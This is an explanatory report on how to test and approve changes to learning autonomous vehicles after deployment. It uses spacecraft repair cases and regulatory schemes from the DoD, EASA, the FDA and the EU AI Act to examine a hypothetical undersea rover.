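The team had become cautious about corrections before the flight. From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, according to the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report*. Each correction altered software that had passed several rounds of testing, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. The team often left a known bug in place and restricted the experiment to avoid triggering it. Limpet's operators could do the same by keeping the current policy and keeping Limpet out of one kind of terrain while they tested an update.

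Changing the mission plan can also expose faults. Shortening the experiment from six days to two removed the spare time between activities, and the planner sometimes could not find a plan within its time limit. The original tests covered every pair of parameter values, but at least one failure required a particular combination of three. The testers had also assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour.

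It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the moments when the planner might have to make a new plan. The two days contained 172,800 possible start times, one for each second. The engineers identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or between them. They found two more bugs, and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of start times. This shortcut worked because they could read the planner's rules. A neural network has no such rules to read, so Limpet's testers would have to search for the points where its choices change.

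### Voyager 1: a repair nobody could test

The Voyager 1 fault of November 2023 began when a memory chip failed, and engineers repaired the damage by radio. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* reports that the failure ruined 256 words of memory, about 3 per cent of the total in the computer that packages data. The backup computer could not take over because its memory had failed in 1981.

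The memory readout let the engineers work out which code was missing, but no free space was large enough to hold it all. They split the code into sections, stored these in different places, and updated references to them in the rest of memory. On 18 April 2024, they sent the section that handles engineering data, and the reply two days later showed that it worked, according to NASA. Commands sent on 19 May restarted two science instruments immediately, but the other two needed more work, SpaceNews reports.

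Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that the team no longer had development tools, test hardware or a software emulator for this computer. The engineers wanted to make the repair quickly, so they chose not to build a simulation and checked the code "by inspection only".

The success does not prove that inspection is enough. Voyager 1 could still receive commands and point its antenna at Earth, which Surveyor and Viking could not do after their faults. The first correction also changed only how the spacecraft packaged data that was already unreadable, so a mistake would probably have done little further harm.

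These cases also cannot show how often such faults occur, because engineers and journalists write much more about dramatic losses and rescues than about commands that worked or mistakes caught in time. Mudgway reports that the ground network sent 269,500 commands to the two Viking orbiters, and both kept working until they ran short of the gas that controlled their orientation. Combining that total with the lander's loss would not give a useful failure rate, because switching on a camera is much less risky than rewriting memory.

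### If the change had been a learned weight

Surveyor's investigators could find a value at the wrong address by searching the command records, because each value had a definite meaning, such as an antenna angle or a panel limit. A single weight in a neural network usually has no such meaning. If Limpet began to choose steep routes, its operators could compare its weights with a copy on shore to detect a transmission error or a dead chip, but a match would not show whether training had produced a bad policy. To find that out, they would have to run the policy on many scenes and study its choices, much as Viking's engineers simulated the wrong antenna angles.

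Damage to a network might also be harder to notice than the fault on Voyager, which made its data unreadable immediately. A policy with 3 per cent of its weights corrupted might still choose routes that look reasonable.

Review before sending would change even more. Voyager's engineers could check their correction by reading it because they had documentation for the computer's instructions. Nobody could check changes to 250,000 weights by reading them. A mission that sends retrained networks therefore needs a working simulator, regression tests and people who can run them until it ends. A policy with only two weights, like the one in coactive learning, is an exception because people can check it by hand. Even readable changes can be dangerous, as the Surveyor, Viking and Phobos commands were.

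Restoring a setting is simple while contact lasts. Surveyor's operators could have corrected both damaged settings at any time before 2 November if they had noticed the mistake. A bad lesson is harder to remove because it can change many weights at once, and later lessons build on the result. Rolling back to an earlier version would discard the good lessons along with the bad one. The operators could instead retrain the policy on shore without the bad ranking, but the new policy would need its own tests.

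Sending a one-megabyte network would also take longer. At Voyager's command rate, it would take almost six days, while the 256 words that Voyager lost (4,096 bits) would take a little over four minutes. Limpet would still need a safe fallback and a working link during that time, so its designers should prevent both operator feedback and training from changing the settings that control the fallback or the link.

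## Official rules and expert guidance on systems that change after approval

Limpet's designers can lock the fallback and the link against learned changes, but somebody still has to decide which other changes need approval. Regulators and expert groups have addressed that question for weapons, aircraft, medical devices and other products. Some want new tests after any change, some accept only models that have stopped learning, and some approve a range of changes in advance. Their documents show what experienced people consider prudent but rarely rest on experiments that compare approval rules, so a rule's existence is weak evidence that it works.

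### Retesting after any change

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the testing rules from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check "any further changes" to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. They must also look for new operating states, roughly the distinct modes a system can be in. The department's head of operational testing can order separate tests of each new or revised state. A change to the rules for switching between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

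The clause does not distinguish between changes that programmers write and changes that a system learns. A team that sends a gated update every 13 weeks could follow it. If Limpet learned onboard, it would need new tests each time it learned overnight.

The rules about operating states also fit learned changes poorly. Limpet might have four states: driving, sampling, communicating and waiting in safe mode. The week-40 lesson changed where Limpet drives without adding a state or changing the rules for switching between states. A team that looked only for new states would find nothing to test. The words "any further changes" cover the lesson, but the directive calls only for "appropriate" testing, so people still have to judge how much is enough.

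The directive does not explicitly cover unarmed systems, though the department recommends its principles for all autonomous systems. The guidebook offers advice, with no claim that its methods guarantee success. Some of that advice is disputable. For example, the department suggests plotting failures over time to predict future performance, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad fix can raise the failure rate without limit.

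The department calls test results a "snapshot" when a system keeps learning in the field. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but they would have to judge whether it was sensible and how it would affect the vehicle on other brown surfaces. The department expects this to be hardest when the system is difficult to regression test and when important situations are rare, both of which are true of Limpet. The department also warns that outdated or excessive testing could delay useful learning.

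One of its remedies is *code isolation*, which keeps safety-critical software separate so that a change elsewhere needs only a short test. Limpet's operators could then quickly approve a new way of choosing pictures and save the full set of tests for changes that affect braking. The route policy contains no braking software, but it determines how often Limpet has to brake near a trench, so a short test would not be enough.

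Existing approval procedures can also miss many safety-critical issues. The department describes a team that analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the required airworthiness and safety reviews but before flight testing. The team looked for unsafe commands and bad timing as well as broken parts. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One finding was that the safety manoeuvre for handing control to a human might be unsafe. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident.

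### Approving only a frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterwards. It therefore gives manufacturers no route to approval for an aircraft that learns in flight. They can still retrain a model on the ground, but the retrained model is a change to an approved design and needs its own approval.

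The paper does not set out what evidence would be enough to allow learning in operation, and its restriction does not mean EASA has found such learning unsafe. The restriction is also less of a burden for an airline than it would be for Limpet's owners, because an aircraft lands after every flight and engineers can install a corrected model while it is on the ground. If Limpet's owners followed the same rule and could not test updates well enough on shore, they might have to leave a known fault uncorrected for years.

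### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a way to avoid a new application for every change. Since December 2022, US law has let it approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI divides such a plan into three parts, which Limpet's operators could copy:

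| Part of the plan | What Limpet's version might contain |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retraining may move each weight in the route scorer by up to 10 per cent, and may change nothing else |
| Protocol for making them | Which rankings to use, how to retrain, which tests the new policy has to pass, and how to send it |
| Assessment of their impact | Less track slip, but possibly more driving on steep ground |

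With this plan, the operators would handle different updates as follows:

- The week-40 ranking moves the weight for soft ground by 4 per cent, and the new policy passes every test. The operators can send it without further approval.
- Another ranking moves a weight by 6 per cent, but in simulation the new policy climbs a 17-degree slope. It breaks the 15-degree limit, so the operators may not send it.
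- A third ranking moves a weight by 15 per cent. The operators need new approval, even if the policy passes every test.
- The sponsors decide to look for carbon instead of animals. That changes Limpet's purpose, so it also needs new approval.

The plan has to state what the 10 per cent is measured from. If each update could move a weight by 10 per cent from its previous value, 20 updates could make it about 6.7 times as large (1.1^20). Measuring from the version the reviewers approved prevents this. Even then, a limit on weights does not directly limit behaviour, because a small change can make Limpet choose a different route. The tests in the protocol therefore matter more than the size of the permitted range.

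FDA plans can also cover changes that a device makes automatically. In principle, Limpet could run the protocol's tests on board and install any policy that passed. But unlike Limpet's owners, a manufacturer can recall a faulty device.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The Act sets no numerical limit on the size of those changes.

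Article 15 also deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that keep learning must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Limpet would have such a loop if it avoided ooze and therefore received few labels that could correct its errors about ooze. This is another reason to request some pictures at random.

These obligations do not apply yet, so there is no record yet of how assessors treat a system that learns. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Legislators wanted the standards that clarify the rules to be ready first, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*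 explains.

Rules like these also depend on developers recognising that the rules apply to them. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report that when a US military AI office asked weapons and equipment programmes to report whether they used AI, none replied, although the office's own count was several hundred. Budgets or politics may have played a part, but Porter and colleagues also blame disagreement over what counts as AI. Limpet's team could disagree in the same way over what counts as "substantial", so its plan should define the term with numbers and examples before departure.

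### Which rules apply to a probe or an ocean vehicle

| Rule or guidance | Does it bind Limpet or a NASA science probe? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, it covers weapons |
| US defence guidebook | No, it is advice, even for military vehicles |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, if the AI serves only scientific research |
| EASA's concept paper | No, it is guidance for civil aviation |
| FDA change plans | No, they cover medical devices |

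The AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and AI used exclusively for military purposes. Limpet's status under the Act could change if its owners sold it. For example, an energy company that used Limpet as a safety component in supplying gas might have a high-risk system, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

All these documents are therefore mainly analogies for a science mission, and the mission's own reviewers have to decide. Limpet's institute could set up a board like the one that reviewed Deep Space 1's software changes and give it a written plan like the FDA's. The board should include people who did not train the policy, since nobody outside the institute would be checking its work.

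### Authority that grows with evidence

Tate and colleagues proposed their licensing scheme at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. A licence starts narrow and widens as evidence accumulates. In their example, a reconnaissance drone first gets a licence for light winds over flat ground. It then gets separate licences for stronger winds and for ground with obstacles, but not for the two combined. It gets a general licence last.

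Each licence rests on one or more *dependability cases*, which are assurance cases that can cover qualities such as reliability and security as well as safety. The evidence can concern how engineers built the system or how the finished system behaves. Tate and colleagues ask only for enough assurance for the task, not proof beyond all doubt.

Limpet could begin on firm, flat mud, then add firm slopes, then soft, flat ooze, and finally soft slopes. It would make only one decision a week. If the operators wanted 52 weeks without a failure before each extension, Limpet would get its full licence after three years, with two years of the mission left. Each year without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.6 per cent per decision. An update could also weaken the evidence for licences Limpet already held. Tate and colleagues describe such an update as a double effort,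 because engineers have to make the change and then license the result.

They also describe a test that became part of the system it was testing. On the Boeing 787, one check scored whether a transponder's data packets were correctly aligned. Developers built this check into the routine that handled misaligned packets, but they set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during tests, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. If Limpet started to use its slip monitor to correct its own steering, the operators would need a separate check on those corrections.

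A licensing scheme needs data, and engineers have to plan how to collect it before a distant vehicle departs, because nobody can add a sensor during the mission. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backwards from the argument to the evidence it needs, then to the measurements and the instruments that take them. For example, a claim that Limpet can always brake before a trench needs a record of stopping distances, and so a sensor to measure them.

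Porter and colleagues recommend a built-in system that records, stores and shares data from ordinary use as well as from tests. They also want testers to have legal rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data, because a supplier's trade secrets can prevent testers from seeing how an otherwise understandable system works. A supplier might also go out of business over five years, so Limpet's institute should hold its own copies.

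Porter and colleagues suggest that a system too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate should be treated like a newly qualified doctor. It trains in all its skills but at first uses only the least risky ones, under supervision. Meanwhile it records what it would have done with the riskier ones, much as a policy does in shadow mode. Limpet's closest supervision would have to come in the first few weeks, while a ship was still overhead and could recover it.

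Licensing also has practical obstacles. According to a later note from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the US military's safety authorities work largely apart from the people who develop and test systems. Tate and colleagues concede that they cannot say in advance how to carry out every step of their scheme.

### Checking each policy or checking how it learns

None of these schemes settles whether people should test every policy that a learning system's training produces, or test the training process and trust its results. In the technical companion to their report, Tate and colleagues cite a testing method that judges an autonomous program only by its performance. They disagree with that limit and consider it essential to assess how a system decides as well as what it decides.

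The argument for testing each policy has three premises:

1. The policy that Limpet runs this week determines where it drives.
2. Evidence about earlier policies may not apply to this one.
3. The operators can test this policy before Limpet uses it.

The premise that the current policy determines the route is hard to dispute. The premise about earlier evidence is usually right, except where a proof covers a whole range of weights or engineers have good reason to think the new policy is no worse. The weakest premise is that the operators can test the policy first. Under onboard learning, they may not have a copy of it. With gated updates, they have one but can test it only on seabed they know how to simulate.

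Testing each policy can also miss a fault in how it learns. Tate and colleagues give the example of an engine that learns to mix fuel and air at different temperatures. Its behaviour depends on how much experience it has, so they want testers to examine it at several levels of experience and to test the algorithm that adjusts the mixture. Similarly, Limpet's policy might pass its tests in week 41 while the training algorithm was slowly erasing what the policy had learned about a rare type of slope.

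The argument for checking the learning process runs differently:

1. The process stays the same while the policies change.
2. Testers can find out what kinds of policy it will produce.
3. Those policies are safe.

If all this is true, one thorough check before departure could replace hundreds of later ones. But the premise that the process stays the same is doubtful for a system trained on operator feedback, because the operators are part of the process. When they leave or change their minds about what matters, the same algorithm gets different feedback.

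It is also hard to predict which policies will result. Tate and colleagues warn that an enemy could teach a military system a bad habit when little is at stake and exploit it later. Limpet has no enemy, but a series of careless rankings could also teach it a bad habit. Testers could simulate many missions with different seabeds and ranking mistakes, then examine the resulting policies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of lessons produce a safe policy, they would need 299 independent lessons with no unsafe policy among the results. A computer could run that many, but the result would apply only to the simulated missions.

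Even a 99 per cent chance that each update produces a safe policy may be too low when a system learns often. If updates are independent, the chance that every policy is safe would be 82 per cent after 20 updates (0.99^20) and 7 per cent after 260 weekly updates. A good process can also produce a policy that is wrong for its surroundings. Tate and colleagues describe an aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing, so it learns to brake more gently and use more runway. The learning has worked as intended, but the aircraft could now overrun a short runway.

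Checking the process is still worthwhile because it can answer questions that testing a single policy cannot. Tate and colleagues list several of these questions from earlier research, such as how well the system handles data it did not train on, how quickly it adapts, and whether it filters out abnormal inputs. They also cite work requiring checks on both the system and the mechanism that changes it.

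The FDA's plans combine the two approaches. Reviewers approve the process once, and the manufacturer then tests each version it produces. Limpet's operators could do the same with gated updates. If Limpet learned onboard, they would have to rely more on checking the process before departure, and on proofs or monitors that limit what any new policy can do. If the policy was small enough, they could also have Limpet send up a copy a few times a year and test it on shore.

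### Approval that can lapse

An approval can become out of date even if the policy never changes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues called for *continuous assurance cases*, which also record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence so that new information from the field can strengthen, cast doubt on or invalidate a claim. After an update, engineers recheck only the claims that depend on what changed.

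For Limpet, such a case might work like this:

| News | Effect on the assurance case |
|---|---|
| Another 26 weeks pass without a failure | The claim about the failure rate becomes stronger |
| The tracks brake 20 per cent less well | The 3-metre braking limit is no longer safe, because Limpet now needs about 3.6 metres |
| A new route policy arrives | The operators recheck the claims about routes, but the braking calculation stands |
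| Limpet revises its list of seabed types | Every claim that uses those types needs another look |

Continuous revision suits a mission with no breaks, unlike the revisions between missions that Asaadi and colleagues preferred. It would save work if the links between claims were right, but a missing link would be dangerous because the operators would leave a claim in place after its evidence had failed. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and have not tested the idea on a working system. They say researchers still need to develop principled rules for how new evidence should change a case.

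Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, go further and propose that a robot should lose authority automatically when its results fall below the required standard. They work for Wybe Labs, the company behind the scheme. Under their September 2026 proposal, each authorisation covers one robot, one type of task and one site. It starts as provisional, and the robot earns full status through supervised work. If its results later fall short, the authorisation is suspended and the robot drops one level of autonomy. The levels run from A0, remote control, to A5, full autonomy with no supervision or limits.

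The way a robot learns caps its level:

| How the robot learns | Highest level |
|---|---|
| It doesn't (frozen) | A4, high autonomy within limits |
| Gated updates | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| Learning shared across a fleet | A2, supervised work, unless each site approves the updates |

Under the caps, gated updates count as no riskier than a frozen policy, which is reasonable only if the gate works well. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated empirically.

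The thresholds also require less evidence than they appear to. In one example, a robot has to complete 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, a robot that needed one intervention could have a true rate of nearly 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. Even a robot that needed none could have a true rate three times the limit.

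The consultancy NCC Group warns that regulators can reduce "safe enough" to whatever is easiest to measure. Intervention rates would be a particularly bad measure for Limpet because its operators can hardly ever intervene in time, so it would have an excellent score however badly it drove. Blocked proposals, track slip and stopping distances would be more informative.

Limpet's designers would also have to decide what happens when an authorisation lapses. In Eide and Holt's scheme, a robot in difficulty withdraws to a safe position, notifies somebody and waits for help. Limpet might wait a week for an answer, and nobody could come to help it, so it would need permission to drive to firm ground and continue with a restricted, previously tested policy.

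The designers would also need a rule for when Limpet's reports stop arriving. If its authority lapsed immediately, a broken relay at the surface could halt a healthy vehicle, but if it never lapsed, a vehicle with a dangerous policy could keep driving because nobody had received the evidence against it. As a compromise, they could let Limpet continue for a few weeks on ground where it already has a good record, then have it stop on firm ground until contact resumes.
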